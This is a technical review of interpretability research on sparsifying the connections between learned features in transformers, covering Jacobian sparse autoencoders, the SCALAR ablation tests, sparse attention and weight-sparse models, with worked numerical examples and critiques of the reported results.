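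The frozen graph shows what information moves between positions but not why the heads read from particular positions. In the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", features for "large" connect directly to the prediction "small". The word "opposite" also matters, partly because it affects which positions the heads read, and freezing the attention weights removes that influence. To recover it, Draye and colleagues separately traced which features affect the keys and which affect the queries. In a model they retrained to use fewer attention connections, features for both "opposite" and "large" drove the keys, and features for the bracketed word drove the queries.

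An L1 penalty on the frozen Jacobian would be easier to compute, but it would also miss effects on attention patterns, so a latent that only influences a head's attention pattern would have no edges.

### Bounds on attention's sensitivity

A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. The local version is the largest singular value of the Jacobian at a point. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih prove in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) that standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs.

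Dot-product self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant on unbounded inputs because its sensitivity through the attention scores can grow without limit. Take three tokens with the one-dimensional inputs 0, R and −R, and let each input serve as its own query, key and value. The token at 0 has a query of 0, so it gives every token a weight of 1/3. Its output changes with its own input at a rate of 1/3 through the values plus 2R²/3 through the scores. The total is 67 for R = 10 and 6,667 for R = 100. Kim and colleagues propose computing the scores from distances between queries and keys instead, which gives a finite Lipschitz constant if queries and keys share weights.

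Normalization limits the size of the inputs in real transformers. Castin and colleagues prove that, for inputs of limited size, the Lipschitz constant grows at most as √n, where n is the length of the text. They also measured local constants on texts of up to 100 tokens. In BERT, the constant grew roughly as the fourth root of n. Inputs they constructed to be difficult reached the √n rate. In trained GPT-2, the constant could grow faster than √n, apparently because input size also varied with text length.

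The softmax itself is less sensitive. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) proves that it never stretches a distance by more than a factor of 1/2. Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, give a tighter bound for the largest singular value of the softmax's Jacobian,

p₁(1 − p₁ + p₂),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two largest weights. It is 0.5 when two tokens share the attention equally and 0.0198 for weights of 0.99 and 0.01. Uniform attention over 1,024 tokens gives about 0.001.

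The low value for uniform attention depends on the choice of norm. If half of the 1,024 scores rise by a small amount ε and the other half fall by ε, each weight changes by about ε/1,024, but the absolute changes add up to about ε. *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability* (2026) measures this total and finds that near-uniform attention over many tokens has close to the maximum sensitivity. It also finds that attention can become more concentrated while remaining highly sensitive.

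Yudin and colleagues turned their bound into a penalty called JaSMin, which takes the logarithm of the bound at the most sensitive position in each head and sums it over heads and layers. It pushes attention towards either uniform weights or a single token. On CIFAR-100, it raised an image transformer's accuracy under a PGD attack of 4/255 from 13.1% to 18.9%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 91.1% to 88.8%. Under the stronger AutoAttack at 2/255, accuracy rose only from 2.1% to 3.6%. A variant that allows more flexible attention patterns doesn't work directly with a causal mask, because its penalty is infinite for the first few tokens.

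JaSMin would be a poor guide to sparse computation because it favours both attention to a single token, which gives the value path few edges, and uniform attention, which gives it as many as possible.

### Gated MLPs

A gated MLP computes each hidden unit as the product of two numbers, one of which acts as an adjustable gate for the other. The common SwiGLU version computes

MLP(x) = W_down(SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x)),

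where SiLU(z) is z times the sigmoid of z, a smooth function similar to the GELU. By the product rule, its Jacobian has two terms:

J = W_down[diag(a)W_up + diag(b)W_gate],

with a = SiLU(W_gate x) and b = (W_up x) ⊙ SiLU′(W_gate x). The first term holds the gates fixed and changes the numbers they multiply, while the second changes the gates.

For a JSAE, we multiply the Jacobian by U on the left and V on the right. The closed form needs both W_up V and W_gate V, so it takes four matrix multiplications instead of three. Farnik and colleagues expected this extension to be fairly easy, and they seem to be right about the calculation. Jaca and colleagues computed exact SwiGLU Jacobians token by token in their 1.5-billion-parameter model, but they measured the Jacobians' size, not their sparsity.

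Whether JSAEs would find few edges in a gated MLP is a separate question. Consider one hidden unit with a gate input of 2 and an up input of 3. Its activation is SiLU(2) × 3 = 5.28, with a slope of 3.27 with respect to the gate input and 1.76 with respect to the up input. If the up input were 0, the slope for the gate input would also be 0, but the gate would affect the activation again once the up input changed. The gate's edge can therefore be strong on one token and absent on another.

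Products also make it harder to divide the credit between inputs. Multiplying each input by its slope gives a credit of 6.54 for the gate and 5.28 for the up input. These add up to 11.8, more than twice the activation of 5.28. Removing either input alone would reduce the activation to zero.

Farnik and colleagues found that most links between latents are close to linear, but this would need retesting on gated MLPs. Shabalin and Piotrowski found a poor match between the Jacobians of transcoders and MLPs in gated models. Without a comparable ungated model, we can't tell whether the gates caused it.

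### Sparse attention without a Jacobian

Draye and colleagues make attention easier to trace by retraining the language model itself. Their method penalizes the number of connections between positions and doesn't use a Jacobian. Each connection lets a head at one position read from another, so it can carry many latents and is not an edge in the JSAE sense.

One method adds an on-off gate to every attention connection. The gate between positions i and j is open with probability sigmoid(qᵢ·kⱼ), where qᵢ is the query and kⱼ the key. When the gate is closed, the head ignores the value vector at j. Training minimizes the expected number of open gates while holding the model's prediction loss below a chosen target. The weight on closing gates increases when the loss is below the target and decreases when it is above.

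| Model | Original loss | Final loss | Connections kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 3.48 | 3.501 | 0.22% |
| OLMo, 7 billion parameters | 2.24 | 2.287 | 0.44% |

The loss rose slightly in both models, and OLMo's scores on standard benchmarks stayed close to the original model's. The training sequences were short (64 tokens for GPT-2 and 512 for OLMo), so the results may not carry over to tasks that need dense attention over long texts.

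The remaining circuits were smaller. On a task that involves copying a letter from earlier in the prompt, 9 heads accounted for 90% of the sparse GPT-2's preference for the right answer, compared with 61 in the original. Across the tasks tested on both models, the sparse versions needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer attention connections. In attribution graphs, explaining 90% of an edge between two features took 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions on average, and the time to analyse a graph fell from several hours to several minutes.

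A closed gate blocks a token's value from reaching another position, but the output at that position can still depend on the token. The method computes the softmax over all tokens before applying the gates, so a token behind a closed gate still takes attention weight from the open ones. Suppose an open token has weight 0.6 and value 10, and a closed one has weight 0.4. The output is 6, and raising the closed token's score lowers the output at a rate of 0.4 × 6 = 2.4. Draye and colleagues correctly assign closed connections zero attribution when the attention weights are frozen, but the full Jacobian can still have nonzero entries for those connections.

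Unlike JSAE training, sparse post-training changes the language model being explained, though the new model performs about as well. Its smaller circuits show that a model can do these tasks with far fewer attention connections, but the original model may do them differently.

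## Ablation tests and other ways to sparsify connections

JSAE training makes most of the Jacobian's entries small, but it doesn't remove any connection between active latents. A small entry means that a slight change to the upstream latent hardly affects the downstream one. Deleting the connection is a larger change, because it removes the upstream latent's whole contribution to the downstream one, and thousands of deletions that are harmless individually may do damage together. Counting small entries, as Farnik and colleagues did, is therefore not enough to determine how many edges we could remove. To find out, we can run an ablation test, in which we delete edges and measure how much the model's output changes.

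### The SCALAR procedure

Fillingham and colleagues designed SCALAR as such a test. Their main model is the toy transformer with 216,000 parameters, which has four layers and predicts the next character in Shakespeare's plays. With an SAE of 512 latents on each side of an MLP, there are 512 × 512 = 262,144 possible edges. The test has four steps:

1. Rank the edges by importance, using integrated gradients.
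2. Keep the n strongest edges and delete the others.
3. Run the pruned model on 50 prompts and compute the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between its predictions and the original model's. The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they move apart.
4. Repeat this for 35 values of n, plot the divergence against n, and take the area under the curve.

The area is the SCALAR score, and lower is better. Suppose a pair of SAEs has four possible edges, and the divergence is 2 with one edge, 0.5 with two and 0.1 with all four. The area under the straight lines joining these points is 1.25 + 0.6 = 1.85.

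Integrated gradients measure importance better than the Jacobian because they account for the slope at every point between zero and a latent's actual value. The credit for an upstream latent is its activation times the average slope of the downstream latent with respect to it, as all upstream latents rise together from zero to their actual values. Suppose a single upstream latent z has activation 3 and the downstream latent is ReLU(z − 1). The slope at z = 3 is 1, and multiplying it by the activation gives 3. The average slope from 0 to 3 is ⅔, so the integrated gradient is 2, the true downstream value. Fillingham and colleagues approximate the average with five points, repeat the calculation for 576 samples of text, and rank each edge by its root mean square credit.

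An upstream latent may keep its edge to one downstream latent but lose it to another, so the test computes each downstream latent separately. For each one, it sets to zero every upstream latent that has no surviving edge to it, runs the MLP and the output encoder, and records only that downstream latent's value. It then decodes all the recorded values together and runs the rest of the model. The test therefore includes nonlinear effects that a derivative would miss.

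The horizontal axis is linear in the number of edges, so half of it lies above 131,072 edges, while graphs of up to 1,024 edges take up only 0.4%. The score therefore depends heavily on how the SAEs perform with most of their edges in place, and is less informative about graphs small enough to read. The curve also doesn't reach zero when every edge is present, because the SAEs reconstruct the activations imperfectly, so a pair of SAEs can get a bad score for poor reconstruction as well as for needing many edges.

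### The JSAE scores

The table gives the scores for ordinary TopK SAEs and for JSAEs at each of the four MLPs.

| Layer | Ordinary SAEs | JSAEs | Improvement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 977 | 6,860 | −602% |
| 1 | 55,500 | 41,900 | 24.5% |
| 2 | 157,000 | 142,000 | 9.6% |
| 3 | 135,000 | 154,000 | −14.1% |
| Sum | 348,000 | 345,000 | 1.1% |

The JSAEs do better in the two middle layers and worse in the outer two. The gap in layer 0 is very large as a percentage, but both scores there are tiny compared with those in the other layers.

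Fillingham and colleagues report an overall improvement of 8.54%, but this figure appears to come from a unit error. Their summary lists layers 0 and 1 in units of 10,000 and layers 2 and 3 in units of 100,000. Adding the printed numbers without converting them gives 8.57 for the ordinary SAEs and 7.84 for the JSAEs, a reduction of 8.54%. With all four layers in the same units, the reduction is about 1.1%. A separate list of scores for each λ, which has slightly more precise values, gives 1.2%. If the stated uncertainties are independent, the total reduction of about 4,000 has an uncertainty of about 13,000, which is too large to distinguish the two kinds of SAE overall.

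Even the tie depends on a favourable choice of λ. Fillingham and colleagues trained JSAEs with 12 nonzero values of λ and reported the one with the best SCALAR score in each layer, so they used the same score for selection and evaluation. With a single λ for all four layers, every value they tried gives a worse total than ordinary SAEs, and the best value, 0.0018, is 3.2% worse. However, using the penalty only in layers 1 and 2 would lower the total by about 8%, although that figure benefits from the same selection.

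In layers 0 and 3, no nonzero λ beat ordinary training. Fillingham and colleagues suggest that they may have missed the best λ or these layers may be harder to sparsify. The test is also stricter than the penalty in that SCALAR uses one list of edges for all inputs, while a JSAE only has to make the Jacobian sparse at each token. If different tokens use different edges, a JSAE can have only a few strong edges on each token and still need a long list overall.

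### Pruning damage without reconstruction error

A second version of the score sets reconstruction error aside. It compares the pruned model with the same model running on the SAEs' full reconstructions, with no edges deleted. The divergence is then zero when every edge is present, and the area measures only the damage from pruning. Layer 2 shows how differently the two scores behave:

| λ | Compared with the original model | Compared with the unpruned SAEs |
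| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 156,900 | 102,700 |
| 0.0033 | 141,600 | 70,700 |
| 0.0047 | 249,000 | 25,300 |
| 0.01 | 402,700 | 9,500 |

At the lowest nonzero values of λ, the penalty improves the main score but makes pruning slightly more harmful. From 0.0022 to 0.0033, it improves both scores. Above 0.0033, pruning does less and less damage, but the predictions move further from the original model's. At λ = 0.01, pruning damage is 91% lower than with ordinary SAEs, but the main score is 2.6 times as high (lower is better). Deleting edges does little damage at this setting partly because the SAEs already fail to preserve much of what the MLP computes.

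In layer 1, λ = 0.0012 gives the best main score and also cuts pruning damage by 48%. In layer 3, every nonzero λ increases pruning damage. The λ values that Fillingham and colleagues chose for the main score reduce total pruning damage across the four layers by about 12%.

A Jacobian penalty can let us delete more edges for the same additional damage, at least in the middle layers of this model, but the worse reconstruction cancels most of the benefit. The model is very small, and Fillingham and colleagues did not run this test on JSAEs in a larger one. The trade-off might differ in the Pythia models, where Farnik and colleagues found values of λ that hardly affected the language model's loss.

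### Shared latents across layers

Some unnecessary edges come from training SAEs separately. Even when a concept passes unchanged through a layer's skip connection, one latent may represent it before the layer and several narrower latents may represent it after. Each narrower latent then needs an edge from the earlier one.

Fillingham and colleagues designed Staircase SAEs to reduce this duplication. The first layer's SAE has one block of latents, and each later SAE keeps the earlier blocks and adds a new one. The SAEs share their encoder and decoder weights but have separate offsets, so a layer can switch off unneeded earlier latents. The design adds only about 1.5% more parameters. At a given layer, 55–75% of the active latents came from earlier blocks. When each layer could train only its own block, this reuse disappeared.

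The method does not penalize edges, and its larger later dictionaries increase the number of possible edges. Fillingham and colleagues therefore report both the absolute area and a relative score, which is the area divided by the number of possible edges. The mistake with units also affects the toy model's totals here, so the table gives both the stated and the corrected improvements over ordinary SAEs.

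| Location | Absolute, stated | Absolute, corrected | Relative, stated | Relative, corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MLP with normalization and skip connection, toy model | 19.2% | 3.1% | 59.7% | 51.7% |
| Whole transformer layer, toy model | −29.5% | −63.8% | 63.2% | 72.0% |
| MLP with normalization and skip connection, GPT-2 Small | −22.6% | −22.6% | 38.7% | 38.7% |

Fillingham and colleagues prefer the relative score but acknowledge that adding inactive latents can inflate it. The problem is more serious than in the toy model. The test stops at 262,144 edges for both kinds of SAE. That limit covers every possible edge between two ordinary SAEs, but only a twentieth of those between Staircase SAEs around the last transformer layer. If both kinds had identical ablation curves, the Staircase SAEs would still get a relative score 95% lower there. Around an MLP, where Staircase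 SAEs have twice as many possible edges, identical curves would give a 50% improvement, close to the corrected figure of 51.7%.

The absolute score is more useful to someone reading the graph. By that measure, Staircase SAEs do about as well as ordinary ones around the toy model's MLPs and worse in the other two tests. Their latents are no harder to understand. In a blinded comparison of 1,000 latents of each kind from GPT-2 Small, people preferred the ordinary latents 348 times and the Staircase latents 342 times, and had no preference in the rest.

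A looser way to align the layers is to train the latents at each layer to predict the latents at the next. Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026) did this for eight language models in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, working backwards from the last layer and keeping the models' weights fixed. They found stronger correspondence between adjacent layers than comparable methods produced. They also warn that measures of correspondence partly measure what the method trains for, and put more weight on interventions and ablations. The same caution applies to counting small Jacobian entries after training with a Jacobian penalty.

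### Rotation towards the Jacobian's singular vectors

Coordinates with sparse interactions might not require a large dictionary at all. In *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) look for them with a linear change of coordinates that never has more features than the original activations have dimensions. They start at the last layer and work backwards, in four steps for each earlier layer:

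1. Rotate the activations to their principal axes, drop directions that hardly vary, and rescale the rest to equal variance.
2. Compute the Jacobian from these coordinates to the next layer's features at every data point, and stack all the matrices into one tall matrix.
3. Rotate the coordinates to the right singular vectors of the stacked matrix, which are the input directions that its singular value decomposition picks out.
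4. Drop directions with singular values near zero, which hardly affect the next layer, and scale the others by their singular values.

For a single data point, the singular value decomposition makes the Jacobian diagonal. Bushnaq and colleagues describe their choice of basis for a whole dataset as a guess and do not prove that it gives the sparsest interactions.

The guess fails for the toy network from the first section. If the network's two inputs are independent standard normal variables, JᵀJ averaged over the data is 2 times the identity matrix. The stacked Jacobian therefore has two equal singular values, and the method does not favor one rotation over another. Yet rotating the axes by 45 degrees splits the network into two separate functions. An L1 penalty would find this rotation, because the rotation lowers the average L1 norm from 3 to 2.

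Bushnaq and colleagues also tested their coordinates by deleting edges. They ranked the edges by integrated gradients and searched for the smallest number that preserved a given accuracy or loss. On a CIFAR-10 classifier, the new coordinates needed fewer edges than principal components. On two language models, GPT-2 Small and a one-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, they were sparser than principal components in some cases, but the interactions remained fairly dense and the features were no easier to interpret. One possible explanation is that language models represent more concepts than they have dimensions, and a rotation cannot separate them. Bushnaq and colleagues knew this and chose to test the simpler possibility first.

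### One latent per neuron

JSAE edges run from one side of an MLP to the other and ignore which hidden units, or neurons, they pass through. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) instead makes the inputs to each neuron sparse. A crosscoder is a relative of the SAE that uses one set of latents to reconstruct the activations at many layers at once. If latent j has activation uⱼ and decoder direction vⱼ, and aₖ holds the weights into neuron k, the latent contributes

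uⱼ(aₖ · vⱼ)

to the sum inside the neuron. The penalty is the average absolute value of these contributions, leaving out the largest one at each neuron and token. The factor aₖ · vⱼ is the derivative of the neuron's sum with respect to the latent. This is therefore an L1 penalty on a Jacobian, with each entry weighted by the latent's activation and the largest entry exempt.

The penalty comes from an attempt to prove bounds on a language model's loss. The proof treats each neuron as if a single latent drove it, and the penalized terms bound the error of that simplification.

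In a story-writing model with 33 million parameters, the largest latent supplied on average 30% of the total absolute input to a neuron without the penalty. The penalty raised this share to 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction quality, and to 92% with 25% higher reconstruction error. An ablation test confirmed that the smaller inputs had become less important. The test deleted all but the largest input to every neuron in one MLP, with about 20 latents active per token. Performance was measured by how much of the language model's loss the reconstruction recovered, relative to setting the activations to zero. A crosscoder with a moderate penalty kept 63% of its performance, compared with 10% for one trained without the penalty.

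As with JSAEs, a stronger penalty eventually harms reconstruction. At five times the moderate strength, deleting the second-largest input to each neuron lowered performance by only 0.01, but the full reconstruction in that layer had lost half its quality. Automatic explanations of the latents were about as accurate with the penalty as without it. Because the largest input can differ from token to token, the method gives a small graph for each token but not one small graph for the whole MLP.

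### Masks and sparse weights

A learned mask can set connections to exactly zero. The mask is applied to a cross-layer transcoder, a set of transcoders whose features can each contribute to the outputs of several later MLPs. As in ordinary transcoders, fixed weights connect features in different layers. The mask multiplies each of these weights by 0 or 1. Training chooses the mask values, with an L1 penalty that pushes them toward 0. Each feature then depends on the same few upstream features for every input.

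The masked transcoder replaces the original model, keeping only its attention weights and normalization factors. In a preliminary experiment on Pythia-70m, the features chosen for inspection came from a run with about 100 connections per feature. Many features never became active, and reconstruction was poor even with every connection open, because each layer passes its errors to the next. A mask also needs an entry for every pair of features, whereas a JSAE works only with the pairs that are active at a given token.

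Some long lists of connections come from the dictionary rather than the model. A feature that responds to animals may need separate connections to features for elephants, lizards and cats if the dictionary it connects to has no general animal feature. An edge penalty alone may not fix this, and JSAEs can have the same problem.

A more drastic option is to train a new language model with few connections. In their work on weight-sparse transformers, Gao and colleagues keep only the largest weights in each matrix after every training step and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduce the number they keep from the full matrix to the target. Each edge in the resulting circuits is a single nonzero weight, so the graph describes the model directly, without a dictionary.

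They trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of units, or circuit, that kept the loss below a target while every other unit was held at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary transformers with the same training loss. Removing only the circuit severely harmed performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

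The circuit for closing strings has 12 units and 9 edges. One neuron detects a quotation mark, another records which kind it is, and an attention head copies that information to the end of the string. The circuit's four main components have only 41 edges in total, including those outside the circuit, so it might be possible to find such a circuit without choosing a task first. Other circuits are more entangled with the rest of the network. For example, the main components of the circuit that counts nested brackets have 283 edges.

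Gao and colleagues also used the bracket circuit to predict a failure. The circuit measures nesting by averaging a bracket signal over the text, so a long list should dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets. The sparse model did fail this way, and so did ordinary transformers of similar ability. A readable circuit in one model can therefore suggest how another behaves.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. To explain an existing model, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse one alongside it, with learned maps between their activations. Changing the sparse model's signal for which quotation mark to use, then mapping that change to the ordinary model, made the ordinary model much more likely to choose the other mark. The effect was weaker in a second example.

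The table compares the methods on three properties that matter for reading a graph.

| Method | What it makes sparse | Exact zeros | Same edges for every input | Original model kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JSAE | Derivatives between active latents | No | No | Yes |
| Staircase SAE | Duplicate latents across layers | No | No | Yes |
| Local Interaction Basis | Interactions between rotated coordinates | No | No | Yes |
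| Crosscoder with interaction penalty | Latents' inputs to each neuron | No | No | Yes |
| Masked transcoder | Weights between features | Yes | Yes | No, mostly a stand-in |
| Weight-sparse transformer | The model's own weights | Yes | Yes | No, a new model |

None of the methods that keep the original model gives exact zeros. Changing coordinates can only reveal structure already in the model's computation, whereas training a replacement model can create new structure. A clean graph from a replacement is therefore useful only to the extent that it matches the original, which is why the learned maps between sparse and ordinary models matter.

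### Circuits made of ordinary neurons

The nonlinear function in an MLP acts on each neuron individually, so neurons are already separate units in one sense. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked whether neurons are also sparse enough to serve as circuit nodes without a dictionary. They studied the computation that determines whether Llama 3.1 8B outputs a singular or plural verb after phrases such as "The athlete that the managers like". They ranked the neurons by importance, kept the top ones and replaced the other neurons' activations with averages.

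About 200 neurons preserved nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb, and replacing just those neurons removed nearly all of it. Circuits made of SAE latents needed a similar number of nodes. The usual comparison had put neurons at a disadvantage because it used the coordinates of the MLP's output instead of the hidden units. Circuits in the output coordinates are about 100 times larger.

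The ranking method also affected circuit size. Integrated gradients found somewhat larger circuits than RelP, so Arora and colleagues switched to RelP. It holds attention weights, normalization factors and the sigmoid inside each gate fixed, and divides the credit equally wherever two numbers multiply. In the gated unit from the previous section, with a gate input of 2 and an up input of 3, multiplying each input by its slope gave a total credit of 11.8 for an activation of 5.28. RelP gives each input 2.64, so the credits add up to the activation. It also needs one backward pass, compared with ten for their version of integrated gradients.

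These results concern the number of nodes, and the edges look less sparse. Arora and colleagues took the 1,000 most important neurons and deleted the weakest edges between them. Keeping over 80% of the model's preference took about 100,000 edges, or 100 per neuron. A circuit can therefore have few nodes but many edges, which is the problem JSAEs are meant to solve. They also say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Arora and colleagues did not test JSAEs, and Fillingham and colleagues did not test neurons, so their results don't show whether JSAEs or neurons need fewer edges for the same accuracy.

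Shabalin and Piotrowski compared neurons with transcoders more broadly. They kept only the most active neurons in Gemma 3 4B and trained a linear map to correct the pruned output. This changed the model's predictions less than using transcoders did, although the reconstruction error was higher. So some of what transcoders reconstruct seems to have little effect on the model's predictions.

Dictionaries still have advantages for narrow concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that respond to particular two-word phrases and checked the text where each unit was most active. The transcoder feature matched its phrase in 75.6% of cases, while the best neuron almost never did. Neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features when strongly active, but harder to interpret over their full range of activations.

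Researchers can measure how well a dictionary recovers a model's real units by building the model so that those units are known. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a small language model in which only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP are active at a time. They then trained an SAE and a transcoder of matching size on one of the MLPs and compared the learned directions with the directions that the real neurons add to the output. The average cosine similarity to the closest match was 0.71 for the transcoder and 0.47 for the SAE. They did not test JSAEs, but a JSAE's output dictionary is also an SAE. Training a JSAE on a model with known neurons could show whether the Jacobian penalty improves the match by making use of how the MLP computes its output, or makes the connections sparse between directions that the MLP doesn't use.

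## Whether a sparse Jacobian means a simpler computation

Deleting edges shows how much of a graph a model needs, but a graph that passes this test can still be hard to understand. The case for treating a sparse Jacobian as a sign of simple computation has three premises:

1. A computation is easier to understand when each output depends on few inputs.
2. When an output depends on an input, the partial derivative between them is large.
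3. A Jacobian penalty leaves few large derivatives.

If all three hold, the penalty reveals a simpler description of what the network computes. Farnik and colleagues defend this argument with experiments, but they concede that a sparse Jacobian does not have to come from a sparse graph.

### Small derivatives and large changes

A function's derivatives can be zero at a point even when its output depends on its inputs. For example, at (0, 0) the sum inside ReLU(a + b − 1) is −1, so both derivatives are zero. Raising either input alone to 1 leaves the output at zero, but raising both gives an output of 1. If a and b are always 0 or 1, the function is therefore logical AND, which depends on both inputs. At (1, 1) both derivatives equal 1, so a penalty averaged over the data does reflect the dependence, but only through examples where both inputs are 1.

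Farnik and colleagues tested how well derivatives predict larger changes in a real MLP. They took pairs of active latents at layer 15 of Pythia-410m and subtracted 1 from the input latent, a substantial change given that the median activation of an input latent is 2.5. They held the other input latents fixed and recorded the change in the output latent. If the link between the two latents is a straight line, the output should change by the size of the Jacobian entry. It did so almost exactly for 97.7% of 10 million pairs.

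They also traced how the output latent varies as the input latent moves from zero to at least 5. In a sample of 10,000 of these curves, 88% were straight lines and 10% were flat up to a threshold, then jumped and continued as a straight line. The other 2% had neither shape, and most bent gradually. For a straight line, the slope at one point determines the effect of any change to the input latent, including removing it completely.

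This is good evidence against the objection that derivatives describe only tiny changes, at least for a single plain MLP. (Attention is different, because a saturated softmax can have a slope near zero for the token that matters most.) But the 97.7% figure counts all pairs equally, and most entries in a JSAE's Jacobian are so small that predicting no change would usually be about as accurate as using the slope.

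Each token has 1,024 pairs of active latents, so a failure rate of 2.3% also means about 24 wrong predictions per token among the links to 32 output latents. That is a lot for a graph that is supposed to have only a few important edges per latent. A separate success rate for the strongest edges would be more useful to someone reading the graph.

### Thresholds and the fixed active set

In most of the failures, the Jacobian entry is close to zero but the output latent changes a lot. In a sample of 10,000 pairs from layer 3 of Pythia-70m, 97.5% matched the prediction, 2.1% failed in this way and 0.4% were other outliers. Farnik and colleagues found that the curves for the 2.1% typically have a jump, and that the input latent's activation lies just above it. Subtracting 1 moves the activation below the jump and switches the output latent off.

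TopK can produce such jumps. Suppose the output SAE keeps the two largest latents, and its encoder gives three latents the values 5.00, 3.02 and 3.00. The outputs are then 5.00, 3.02 and 0. Let one input latent affect only the middle value, with a slope of 0.05. Lowering that input latent by 1 reduces the middle value to 2.97, which is now the smallest of the three, so the outputs become 5.00, 0 and 3.00. Based on the Jacobian, the middle output should have fallen by 0.05, but it fell by 3.02. The last output rose from 0 to 3.00, although its row of the Jacobian contained only zeros.

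The tests covered only pairs in which both latents were active, so they would count the middle latent's change as a failure but would not include the last latent. With 65,536 output latents, the 32 active input latents form about 2.1 million pairs per token with inactive output latents. Nearly all of these output latents will stay off after any one change, because TopK keeps only 32 active. But when an active latent drops out, an inactive one normally replaces it, so a failure among the tested pairs usually comes with one among the untested pairs.

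This gap follows from the formula for the active Jacobian, which holds the set of active latents fixed and so leaves out what determines that set. A reader would probably want to know why the contraction latent described earlier is active on "didn" and not on "did". If the latent is inactive on "did", its row of the Jacobian there is zero, whether it narrowly missed the cutoff or has no connection to the input. SCALAR is less vulnerable to this problem because it reruns the MLP and the output encoder after deleting edges.

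### Changes to several latents at once

Both tests change one input latent at a time, so they can miss interactions between latents. The product ab passes both tests perfectly because it is a straight line in a when b is fixed, and a straight line in b when a is fixed. At the point (2, 3), subtracting 1 from a lowers the output by 3, and subtracting 1 from b lowers it by 2, as the slopes predict. But subtracting 1 from both lowers it by 4, while the separate effects add up to 5. The slopes also differ from point to point.

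The AND function can also pass the tests. Starting from (0, 0), changing either input alone between 0 and 1 leaves the output at 0, which counts as linear with a slope of zero. The tests therefore show that the Jacobian usually predicts the effect on one active latent when another changes and the rest stay the same, which is a narrower claim than "the MLP is mostly linear".

Straight-line links were more common with JSAEs than with ordinary SAEs, so the penalty seems to favour coordinates in which the slopes are more reliable. However, if every link were a straight line with the same slope on every token, a single matrix could replace the MLP between the two sets of latents. Any computation that needs an MLP must therefore involve curved links, slopes that vary between tokens, or changes in which latents are active, and the graph for a single token shows none of these.

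### Smaller or sparser

The evidence that a Jacobian penalty leaves few large derivatives comes mainly from counting the entries above a threshold. A commenter on the announcement of JSAEs described a case where this count is misleading. Suppose training changes an MLP only by multiplying its output by a small constant. Every Jacobian entry shrinks by the same factor and fewer exceed the threshold, but each output still depends on the same inputs.

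To check whether the penalty itself only shrinks the entries, Farnik and colleagues treated the Jacobian as one long vector and computed several of its Lp norms. The Lp norm is the p-th root of the sum of the entries' absolute values, each raised to the power p. A larger p makes the norm depend more on the largest entries, and for infinite p the norm equals the largest absolute value. The table shows how these norms distinguish shrinking from sparsity, using a vector with one entry of 10 and 99 entries of 1.

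| Vector | L1 norm | L2 norm | L4 norm | Largest entry | L1 divided by L2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 109 | 14.1 | 10.02 | 10 | 7.7 |
| Every entry halved | 54.5 | 7.1 | 5.01 | 5 | 7.7 |
| Small entries reduced to 0.1 | 19.9 | 10.05 | 10.00 | 10 | 2.0 |

Shrinking a Jacobian lowers all its norms by the same factor, while making it sparser lowers the L1 norm most and barely changes the L4 norm or the largest entry. At layer 4 of Pythia-70m, Farnik and colleagues found mainly the pattern expected from sparsity, with a slight overall shrinkage. This answers the objection as it applies to the penalty's effect on a trained model, although the published check covers only one layer of the smallest model.

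The commenter suggested reporting a quantity that rescaling can't change, such as the ratio in the last column. The post's author replied that the team had considered dividing by the L2 norm, but that this norm depends too heavily on the many small entries. Dividing by the L4 norm or the largest entry seemed more promising.

The same commenter raised a further problem that none of these ratios solves. Suppose the Jacobian between two input latents and two output latents has rows (1, 0.1) and (0.1, 1). If the model represented the first output feature with a vector ten times as long, and every later layer that uses the feature divided it by ten, the model's behaviour would stay the same. But a retrained SAE would give that latent ten times the activation, so the rows would become (10, 1) and (0.1, 1). The number of entries above 0.5 would rise from two to three, making the Jacobian look denser,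 while the ratio of the L1 norm to the L2 norm would fall from 1.55 to 1.20, making it look sparser.

Measuring each latent in units of its own typical activation would cancel this stretch. But TopK compares raw sizes, so it would still keep the stretched latent more often. The measured sparsity would also still depend on the directions of the latents, as the rotation example in the first section illustrated. Exact zeros stay zero however individual latents are stretched, which is one reason the identifiability theorems don't depend on units. In a JSAE, the Jacobian entries between active latents are never exactly zero except by accident, so its sparsity always depends partly on how we measure it.

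### Randomly re-initialized transformers

A method for finding learned structure should find less of it in an untrained network than in a trained one. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this check to ordinary SAEs. They compared trained Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters with several randomized versions of each. In one version, they replaced every weight matrix with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the original. As a further control, they fed a trained model random noise in place of its usual token vectors.

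They scored 100 latents per SAE with the automatic explanation test described earlier. In the larger models, the trained and randomized versions scored similarly, while the noise control scored near chance. In Pythia-70m, the randomized versions scored noticeably lower than the trained one.

Latents in randomized models tended to respond to one or a few specific tokens at every depth, whereas latents in the later layers of trained models responded to a wider range, as we would expect if they represented more abstract concepts. The usual scores don't reflect this difference because a latent that responds to a single word is very easy to explain.

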